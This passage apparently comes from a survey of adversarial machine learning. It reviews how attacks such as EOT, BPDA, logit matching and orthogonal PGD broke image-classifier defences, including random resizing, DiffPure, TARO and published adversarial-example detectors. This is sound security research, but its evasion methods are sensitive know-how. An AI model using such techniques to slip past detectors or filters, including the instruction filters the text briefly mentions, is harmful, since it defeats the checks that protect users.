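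The random resizing and padding defence takes ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, rescales each to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, and places it at a random position in a black square of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The designers' strongest attack optimised the picture against a small fixed set of these patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible.

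EOT estimates the average from a fresh sample of patterns at each step, so it does not need to go through all of them. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the classifier gave every picture the label the attacker had chosen.

### Counting errors when the answer is random

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture so that the defended model gets it wrong on 60% of random draws. A single query then succeeds 60% of the time. If the model classifies the picture five times and errs whenever at least three answers are wrong, it errs about 68% of the time. If the attacker may submit the picture five times and needs only one error, the chance is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The same calculation for a weaker attack, with an error rate of 40%, gives a different picture:

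| What counts as a success | Error rate 60% | Error rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Error on one query | 60% | 40% |
| Majority of five wrong | 68% | 32% |
| At least one error in five tries | 99% | 92% |
| Errors on all of ten draws | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A majority vote helps the defender only if the attack causes errors less than half the time, and otherwise makes things worse. Retries always help the attacker. Whether to assume a majority vote or retries depends on the system. A login check can block a user after a few attempts, while a spammer can usually resend the same message.

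Athalye and colleagues also used the rule in the last row, which is the hardest for an attacker to meet. They counted a picture as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% for stochastic activation pruning at ε = 0.031 and 0.0% for random resizing, so lucky draws cannot explain the results.

Evaluation errors can also favour the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues attacked "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the bug that Fort found let images exceed the perturbation budget. The first version of their paper therefore reported robust accuracy of only 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11% and 14% after the correction. The corrected attack still breaks the defence, but it is unclear whether a better attack would remove the remaining accuracy.

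### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend is based on the argument that adversarial examples mostly lie where natural images are rare. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and can therefore assign a probability to a whole image. PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and changes each one to a more probable value within ε of its input value. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

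PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They ruled out an attack on the whole system because differentiating through the pixel-by-pixel procedure would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it added no robustness.

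Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short vector of random numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starts to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x. It then gives G(z) to the classifier in place of x. If the generator produced only digits that the classifier gets right, this process would remove any adversarial change.

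Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the search worked perfectly. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

over z, where the loss is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. This succeeded on every image, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier requires. A perfect search would return such a picture untouched, so the principle behind the defence gives 0% accuracy.

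Defense-GAN's real search is imperfect, so it moves these pictures somewhere else and the attack fails. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues could lower the accuracy of the actual defence only to 55%. It would be odd to call this robustness, because the remaining accuracy comes from the search's errors, and a better search would make the defence weaker. Defense-GAN's designers had not shown that it was effective on CIFAR-10, which is harder than digits.

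### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this ability in DiffPure, a three-step defence.

1. Add noise. The defence mixes the received picture x with random Gaussian noise n: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. The number t* sets how far to go, and α falls as t* rises. At the usual setting for CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1, the mixture is about 0.95x + 0.32n.
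2. Denoise. The diffusion model removes the noise in 100 small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh randomness.
3. Classify. An ordinary classifier, with no special training, labels the result.

Pixel values run from −1 to 1 here, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.063. The noise has a standard deviation roughly five times as large and is meant to mask the attacker's changes while preserving the object's shape. It must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to keep the image's content recognisable.

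Nie and colleagues supported this with two theorems. The first proves that the distributions of adversarial and clean pictures get steadily closer as noise accumulates. This applies to whole populations of pictures, but an attacker needs only one that survives purification. The second theorem limits how far the purified picture can be from the clean original. That limit is lowest when t* is zero, which means no purification at all, so the theorem describes the damage purification can do and does not prove any benefit. The evidence that DiffPure works therefore had to come from experiments.

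DiffPure was difficult to test properly because an attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system must backpropagate through 100 runs of a large network, and standard software would keep the internal values of all of them in memory. Earlier purification papers had used black-box attacks or approximate gradients for this reason. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient with constant memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.02% without an attack. DiffPure beat earlier adversarial training on the same benchmark by up to 5.44 points.

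### From 71% to about 47%

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attributed much of this result to how the gradient was computed. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it relies on a numerical solver whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. They replaced it with a surrogate purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary differentiation fits in memory. The attacker uses the surrogate only to compute gradients and tests the resulting picture on the full defence. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT draws per step, the defence's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate.

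They found the same flaw in the evaluation of SODEF, a defence that uses no diffusion model and sits on top of an already robust classifier. Under attack, the classifier alone kept 53.69% accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint gradient, but accuracy was only 49.28% when the attack used direct differentiation. The apparent gain came from an error in the attack, and the defence actually made the classifier slightly less robust.

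The standard alternatives were also weak. BPDA left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier because, unlike JPEG compression or a simple filter, the purifier changes even a clean picture considerably. AutoAttack, run with the surrogate gradient, left 63.60%, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend against relying on AutoAttack, the customary test for adversarial training, to evaluate random purifiers.

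Later attacks computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step. During the backward pass, the software recomputes each step's internal values, uses them, and discards them. This takes extra computation but little memory. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different diffusion purifier, used checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and measured 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under attack. DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li (2023), also adds a loss at each denoising step to push the intermediate images off course, and reduced accuracy to 46.88%. But a checkpointed attack by Liu and colleagues in 2025 left accuracy much higher, at 62.11%.

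Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, examined the code behind such attacks and found several faults.

- Many attacks averaged too few random draws. In a test on one CIFAR-10 picture, the gradient kept getting more stable until about 64 draws, while earlier work typically used 10 to 20.
- The recomputed denoising steps could run at slightly different times from the originals because of rounding. Over 100 steps, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself.
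- Some purifiers steer the denoising by comparing it with the received picture. Attack code ignored this second route from the input to the output.
- DiffHammer, another attack, computed gradients for long denoising steps at pictures produced by short ones.

With these faults corrected, ordinary AutoAttack reached 48.05% in only 10 steps, and the gap between it and DiffAttack shrank from nearly 24 points to about one. Most of the advantage credited to DiffAttack's additional losses had apparently come from the bad gradient in AutoAttack.

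| Gradient used in the attack | Source | DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | 46.88% |
| Checkpointed | *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Checkpointed | Liu and colleagues | 62.11% |
| Checkpointed, faults corrected | Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% |

The attacks use different numbers of steps and test pictures, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Four of the six results lie between 45% and 49% despite using different methods. It is therefore fairly likely that the earlier figure of 71% was a measurement error, and that further work on the gradient alone would not lower the results much. However, all six evaluations purify the final picture once and record a single answer.

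### DiffBreak's scoring rules and its theorem

A single purification is one random draw, so its result is weak evidence of how often the defence would fail on the same picture. Liu and colleagues had noticed this and also purified the final picture 20 times, counting the attack as successful if any of the 20 results was misclassified. Accuracy under this rule was 56.25%, and the corrected attack of Kassis and colleagues lowered it to 30.86%.

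They then applied two further rules. Under the worst-case rule, which DiffHammer had introduced, the attack purifies N copies after every step and wins as soon as one of them gets a wrong label. Under a majority vote, the defender purifies N copies, classifies each and returns the commonest label. With attacks of up to 100 steps on a larger classifier, DiffPure gave these results:

| Purified copies (N) | Worst case | Majority vote |
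|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |

Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack, 89.06%, using a single purification per picture, but their worst-case figures gave the attacker up to ten tries after each of up to 100 steps. If an unaltered picture had a 1% chance of a wrong label on each draw, ten draws would produce at least one error almost 10% of the time. Part of the fall to 17% could therefore come from the retries rather than the altered pixels. A fair baseline would give unaltered pictures the same number of tries. The worst-case rule describes an attacker who can resubmit freely, but the majority vote is a better measure of the perturbation's effect.

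Kassis and colleagues also recommend majority voting instead of a single purification, but it is slower. Purifying 128 copies of one small CIFAR-10 picture took 26.5 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy.

Their theoretical claim is that an attack with correct gradients targets the diffusion model more than the classifier. Write z for the purified picture. The chance of a wrong label is an average over all the pictures that the purifier might produce, and its gradient is

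∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | z) · ∇ₓp(z | x) dz

For any fixed purified picture z, the classifier's prediction does not depend on the input x, so the attacker can succeed only by changing the probabilities p(z | x). Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack makes the purifier generate adversarial pictures, which contradicts the usual assumption that its output is always natural and safe.

The equation is correct, but it holds for any random preprocessor with smooth probabilities. It shows that a diffusion model gives no automatic protection, but not how far an attacker can shift the probabilities within a budget of 8/255, or whether accuracy should be 5% or 50%. The theorem also describes the attack as modifying the model's parameters, which is figurative because only the input changes.

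Kassis and colleagues changed the threat model to defeat the majority vote. Their low-frequency attack passes the picture through a chain of learned filters, which spread each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels so that random noise is less likely to cover it. Instead of an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses a threshold on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with 128 copies per vote, and to 0% on ImageNet with 8 copies. This counts against one of the main arguments for purification, that a purifier can handle kinds of attack its designers never anticipated, but it does not refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

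### What the remaining accuracy might be

An undefended classifier has 0% accuracy at this budget, while DiffPure keeps 48% under a majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute the resistance of diffusion purifiers to randomness, which masks the classifier's weaknesses, rather than to the removal of the attacker's changes. Results in *ADBM* give some support for this. When the denoising added no fresh noise, leaving only the first step random, accuracy under attack fell from 45.83% to 41.21%, although accuracy without an attack rose from 90.49% to 93.50%.

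Kassis and colleagues averaged each gradient over up to 128 random draws, twice the number at which it had stabilised in their test, and the majority vote still kept nearly half its accuracy. If randomness only hid the gradient, that much averaging should have exposed it, as it did for random resizing. They attribute the remaining accuracy to dilution, meaning that large changes to individual pixels affect only some of the random paths through the purifier and so often fail to change the majority vote. On that account, randomness provides some robustness, at least against pixel-by-pixel changes within an ℓ∞ budget.

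The attack is so slow that its result remains in some doubt. Computing one gradient with 128 draws took about 53 seconds, so 100 steps on a single 32-by-32-pixel image would take almost an hour and a half. Few evaluators have time to run many restarts or search over different losses at that speed. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a defence does not become more robust when each adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. By that standard, 48% is a good estimate of the accuracy that remains under current attacks, but only an upper bound on what would remain under a more patient attacker.

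### TARO

Newer purifiers treat cleaning as an optimisation problem. They start from the received picture and adjust it step by step until a diffusion model finds it more plausible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the picture at two or three noise levels at each step. A high noise level gives a coarse version u_c, which keeps the general shape and loses most of the attack along with the details. A low level gives a fine version u_f, which keeps the details and perhaps some of the attack. The target for the next step is

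u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

With γ = 1, this is the fine version. The best setting against ℓ∞ attacks was γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the version with two noise levels, more than 20 points above the adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison. But the attack ran for 20 steps and approximated the gradient by backpropagating through only one step of the purifier. When they ran AutoAttack with EOT through the whole procedure, the same version had 71.09% robust accuracy, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way because they tested only 128 images. A variant with an additional network, trained on adversarial examples, did better, at 87.50%.

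Their paper gives a good reason to distrust shortcuts. Suppose a purifier updates its picture z by the rule z′ = z − η · ∇G(z), where G is the purifier's own loss and η the step size. The derivative of this update is

∂z′/∂z = I − η · ∇²G(z)

Unless the programmer asks for second derivatives, standard software treats ∇G(z) as a constant. The last term then vanishes, leaving only the identity I, so what looks like a full white-box attack is really BPDA with the identity as substitute. Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier guided by an image-and-text model. When they restored the second derivatives, the robust accuracy of its two versions fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. Kassis and colleagues found a similar fault with MimicDiffusion, which had a reported robust accuracy of over 92% but kept about 26% under a majority vote of 128 copies.

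TARO's strictest test avoids that mistake, and removing a deliberate block on gradients inside the purifier lowered accuracy by less than two points in the 20-step test. The variant with the additional network also kept 90.10% accuracy on 64 pictures under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to zero. However, the strictest test used AutoAttack, which had overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points compared with PGD and EOT. The PGD tests used the shortcut and 20 steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200. A long PGD attack through the full procedure could lower the accuracy again. Until someone runs one, TARO's results are better evidence that the defence takes a lot of computation to attack than that it is robust.

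### Compressors, and attacks borrowed from other purifiers

Compression can also purify. *Keep It Real*, the 2025 study of neural compressors, found that those producing realistic pictures were harder to attack, and attributes this to the realism itself, not to gradient masking. HiFiC, which is more realistic than Hyperprior, was also harder to attack, but it kept only about 12% accuracy under the best attack. A realistic compressor has to generate plausible detail, much as a diffusion purifier does, and DiffPure also seemed far harder to attack before its evaluators had good gradients.

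An attacker may not need the target's gradients. Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples against a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, using PGD with five EOT draws. They then tested the same 500 ImageNet-style pictures on eight other purifiers without further adjustment, using one fixed classifier and a budget of 4/255. The pictures fooled the classifier between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time across the eight purifiers, including 63.6% for DiffPure and 82.2% for JPEG compression. The average across the eight was 79.5%; the published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier. The purifiers themselves caused some of these errors, since they made the classifier wrong on between 2% and 13% of the pictures even without an attack.

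The attack took 2.3 minutes per adversarial example and did not need to differentiate through the purifier it defeated. The memory and time needed to compute a full gradient therefore gave the diffusion purifiers in this test no real protection. JPEG was the only compressor tested, so it is unknown whether these transferred examples would also defeat the realistic neural compressors.

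## Attacks on detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector tries to recognise adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. This looks easier than classifying them correctly, because the system doesn't have to work out what the original picture showed. The attacker now has to meet two conditions within the perturbation budget:

f(x′) ≠ y  and  g(x′) ≤ τ

Here g is the detector's suspicion score, and the system rejects any input that scores above the threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects. For example, a detector that flags 5% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs does no better than chance.

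Most of this research concerns single images, but the same idea also applies to systems that look for suspicious series of queries and to filters that look for malicious instructions in text.

### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They used three kinds of attacker. The first attacks the bare classifier and doesn't know a detector exists. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows the type of detector but not its weights, and relies on transfer from a copy trained on different data.

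The table gives results for the first two attackers, on MNIST digits unless otherwise noted. "Larger" means that the average ℓ2 change is larger than the change needed to fool an undefended classifier. Principal components are the directions in which a set of data varies, ordered from most variation to least.

| What the defence relies on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
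| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught | Always succeeds, change 10% larger |
| Separate network that examines the picture | 98% caught | Always succeeds, change 13% larger |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% caught, 28% false positives | Succeeds, change 34% larger |
| Last principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
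| Classifier limited to the first principal components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false positives | – |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of pictures | No difference found | – |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds, change 86% larger |
| Disagreement between random versions of the network | 75% caught, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, change 80% larger |
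| Blurring before classification | 80% of weak examples stopped | Succeeds, change no larger |

To defeat the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one model with an extra label, "adversarial". The extra label's score is (d + 1) · m, where m is the classifier's highest score and d is the detector's output, which is positive for suspicious pictures. If m is 10 and d is 0.2, the extra label scores 12 and the merged model outputs "adversarial". If d is −0.2, the extra label scores 8 and the model outputs the classifier's top label. To succeed, a standard targeted attack on the merged model therefore has to make the classifier choose the target label and keep the detector's output negative.

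The principal-component signal was an artifact of MNIST, whose images have borders that are almost always exactly black. The attacks had been brightening these border pixels slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the signal disappeared on them. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the last principal components unchanged.

Two detectors remained somewhat useful. The one based on similarity to training images nearly doubled the change needed to fool it on MNIST, enough for people to start noticing the change. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own.

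The other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and rejected a picture if the predictions varied too much over repeated runs. The merged-model attack failed because the measure of disagreement varied over too many orders of magnitude for the optimiser to handle, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then drew several random versions of the network and searched for one picture to which every version would assign the target label. This succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times as large as before. They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the altered CIFAR-10 pictures still looked unaltered to people.

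### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, describes how an input's neighbours are spread out. The detector runs a picture and a batch of ordinary pictures through the classifier. At each layer, it measures the distances r₁ to rₖ from the picture to its k nearest neighbours and computes

LID = − [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

A high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, LID is about 1.7. With four at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had higher LID than ordinary pictures, and a simple classifier could learn to separate the two.

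LID's designers offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, but they did try to evade it by adding a penalty for high LID to the Carlini–Wagner attack. They reported 0% success. Athalye and colleagues list failure with an unlimited budget, such as this, among their warning signs. The search had got stuck because the gradient shows how to alter the distances to the current neighbours but doesn't account for other pictures becoming the nearest neighbours as the picture changes.

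Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples, which they made without reference to it. The Carlini–Wagner attack can stop as soon as the target label's score equals the highest other score, or continue until it leads by a chosen margin κ, with a larger κ giving higher confidence. The detector was trained on examples with κ = 0, which the classifier only barely misclassifies. The high-confidence examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, and the detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

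A likely reason is that a picture just over the decision boundary lies between two classes in the network's internal representation and has no close neighbours, while one that the network misclassifies with confidence lies among the pictures of its new class. High LID would then be a by-product of certain attacks, a possibility that Athalye and colleagues raise.

Training the detector on high-confidence examples too did not solve the problem in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018). Even when the detector was trained on the same attack at the same confidence κ, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 43% at κ = 20. Training on five confidence levels together gave worse results, with a detection rate below 45% at every level.

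### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial changes are fragile. If the system adds random noise to an adversarial picture, the score of the true class tends to recover. Let y be the label that the classifier gives, i any other label, and z the classifier's raw scores. The detector adds many random draws of noise δ and computes how far label i catches up with y on average:

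T = E[ (zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)) − (zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)) ]

The detector rejects the picture if T exceeds a threshold for any label i. The label whose T exceeds its threshold by the most also serves as a guess at the true class.

Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with 0.2% false positives, and that their correction method restored accuracy to 92.7%. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and averaged each PGD gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false positives.

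Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by splitting T into two terms:

s₁ = E[ zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ]  and  s₂ = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

The first term is high if noise often makes the classifier switch to label i, so it measures sensitivity to noise. The second is the lead of label y without noise, and is high if the classifier is unusually confident. To escape detection, an attack has to keep s₁ + s₂ low. The invented numbers below show whether different attacks are detected if the threshold is 3.

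| Picture | s₁ | s₂ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| PGD | −25 | 40 | 15 |
| Smallest successful change | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | −34 | 40 | 6 |
| Scores copied from an ordinary picture | −9 | 10 | 1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, so its images are classified with far more confidence than ordinary ones, which s₂ detects. An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just over the boundary, so s₂ is tiny, but a little noise pushes the image back across and s₁ is high. Averaging PGD over the noise lowers s₁ by making the wrong label more stable, but the confidence is still high enough for s₂ to detect. This is why the defence-aware test by Roth and colleagues seemed to show robustness.

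The successful attack copies the scores of a real picture. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered picture xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

If xₜ shows a dog, the altered cat picture gets about the same score for every class as a real dog picture, so it is labelled "dog" with normal confidence. Within the original budget of 8/255, this logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise, and more computation, caught 10%, because combining ten tests without raising the false-positive rate requires looser thresholds. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over the noise (the EOT method), the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags ordinary pictures.

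Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a similar attack. Their adversarial inputs matched the average scores of the target class, both with and without noise, and the detector caught at most 2.2% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. They then tried to repair the defence with a small neural network that takes both sets of scores as input. After training on such adversarial inputs, the network caught 62.7% of them, but it caught only 1.7% when the attack also targeted the new detector. Repeating the attack and retraining throughout the detector's training raised this last figure to 2.9%.

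Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that such scores cannot reveal adversarial examples is too general, because they tested only one ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues note that another picture's scores are hard to copy when the classifier has had adversarial training, and they leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

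The usual way to attack a classifier and a detector at once is to minimise a weighted sum, L + λ · g, where L is low when the classifier gives the target label and g is the detector's suspicion score. If λ is too small, the detector catches the result, and if it is too large, the classifier still labels the picture correctly. The best value can change during a search. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls the typical failure perturbation waste, meaning that the attack uses its perturbation budget to push the suspicion score far below the threshold while the picture still has its correct label.

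Their selective attack works on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the step follows the classifier's gradient alone; otherwise it follows the detector's. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the one before. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part. If a is the direction that helps to fool the classifier and b the direction that lowers suspicion, the attack moves along

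a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b

For example, if a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 0), a step along a would raise the suspicion score. The formula instead gives (0, 1). A small step in that direction still moves the input toward the target label and leaves the suspicion score unchanged. Once the classifier outputs the target label, a and b swap roles.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors that nobody had broken. The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and the detector set to a 5% false positive rate.

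| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (plants weaknesses that attacks will find, then recognises their use) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis (inner activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (compares two versions of the classifier) | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (relations between neighbouring pixels) | 3% | – | 98.8% |

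With a perturbation budget of 0.031, orthogonal PGD succeeded every time against all four detectors. The steganalysis result is a little weaker as evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. Neither attack is always better, as the results on dense layer analysis show. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their method without first studying the defence.

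The 2024 paper *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* trains the detector on adversarial examples designed to fool it. It treats the problem as a contest in which the attacker alters the image and the defender adjusts the detector's weights. The same approach had failed for Hosseini and colleagues' score-based detector, so its success must depend on what the detector measures or how it is trained.

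### From detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is less of a shortcut than it seems. Call a detector robust on a picture x if it accepts x with the right label and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x up to distance ε/2:

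1. Run the detector on the received picture x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search within distance ε/2 of x̂ for any picture x′ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in the second step always finds a point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The argument resembles the standard result that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

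The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which its last step uses. It doesn't apply to adversarial patches if the size of a patch is the number of adjoining pixels it covers, because that measure doesn't obey the inequality. A reverse construction turns a classifier robust to ε/2 into a detector robust to ε, though the detector may reject ordinary pictures more often.

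The computational caveat is serious because nobody knows how to do the second step's search efficiently and reliably for a deep network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist without giving anyone a usable robust classifier. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and that the known limits on robust classifiers seem to come from a shortage of data rather than computing power. On that view, we should be as suspicious of a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier as we would be of the classifier itself. This is a reasonable judgement about the state of the field, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

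Tramèr converted the claims of 14 published detectors in this way, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Another was said to detect ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

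The Odds are Odd was one of the two detectors that passed the conversion test. Its claims implied about 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that adversarial training had achieved, yet logit matching defeated it completely. The test can show that a detector's claims are implausible, but passing it is no evidence that the detector works.

### Detectors since 2025

Newer papers differ in how far they test against attackers who know about the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 properties of a picture, such as edges and textures, and gives them to a small classifier. Its test protocol lists three standard attacks on the image classifier and a ready-made collection of adversarial pictures, none of which takes the detector into account. The paper reports robust detection, but the early detectors also did well in such tests.

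*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples and reports that it also recognises four other attacks. The paper separately tests attacks on the detector itself. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one network to another and ends with attacks on the classifier and detector together.

*USAD* (2026) compares a batch of suspect pictures with clean ones. Its attacker has full access to both models and maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, weighted equally. A summed objective like this can waste the perturbation budget, so selective or orthogonal steps would make a stronger test.

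Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report unusually candid figures in *Learning to Verify*. They train a copy of the classifier, called a verifier, on adversarial examples that fool the original and are hard for the verifier too. The system rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, with 5.6% false positives and a budget of 8/255, about 57% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Three attack procedures gave rates within half a percentage point of each other. Under Tramèr's conversion, this result becomes a modest, believable claim of roughly 30% robust accuracy at 4/255.

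An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0 got past the verifier 95.6% of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret this as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, since the verifier was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The size of the budget probably also matters. On a 32-by-32 colour picture, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74, so the ℓ2 attack was allowed a considerably larger change. On STL-10, whose pictures are normally 96 pixels square, the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 5.2, and there the ℓ2 attack succeeded less often than the ℓ∞ attacks (37.6% compared with about 51%).

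## Attacks on defences against repeated queries

A black-box attacker usually has to send the model many slightly different versions of one picture. A defence can make the model's answers misleading, or it can detect the similar pictures and stop answering. Neither approach removes the model's adversarial examples, so these defences work only if they make the search for one impractical.

### Finding adversarial examples from outputs

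A score-based attack follows the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The picture is misclassified once the margin M falls below zero. The attacker can estimate the margin's gradient by finite differences, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write as

g(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ (M(x + μuᵢ) − M(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ,  i = 1, …, n

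Each uᵢ is a random direction and μ is a small step. If a step of 0.01 along u lowers the margin from 3.00 to 2.98, the slope in that direction is −2, and the attacker adds −2u to the sum. The average over many directions approximates the gradient, which the attacker then uses to run PGD, as in the NES attack.

Random search attacks work without estimating a gradient. Square Attack, the best-known example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels by the full perturbation budget and keeps the change if the margin falls. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested Square Attack and NES on undefended networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and both succeeded at least 99% of the time. Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries on CIFAR-10 and 74 on ImageNet, while NES needed 347 and 1,406.

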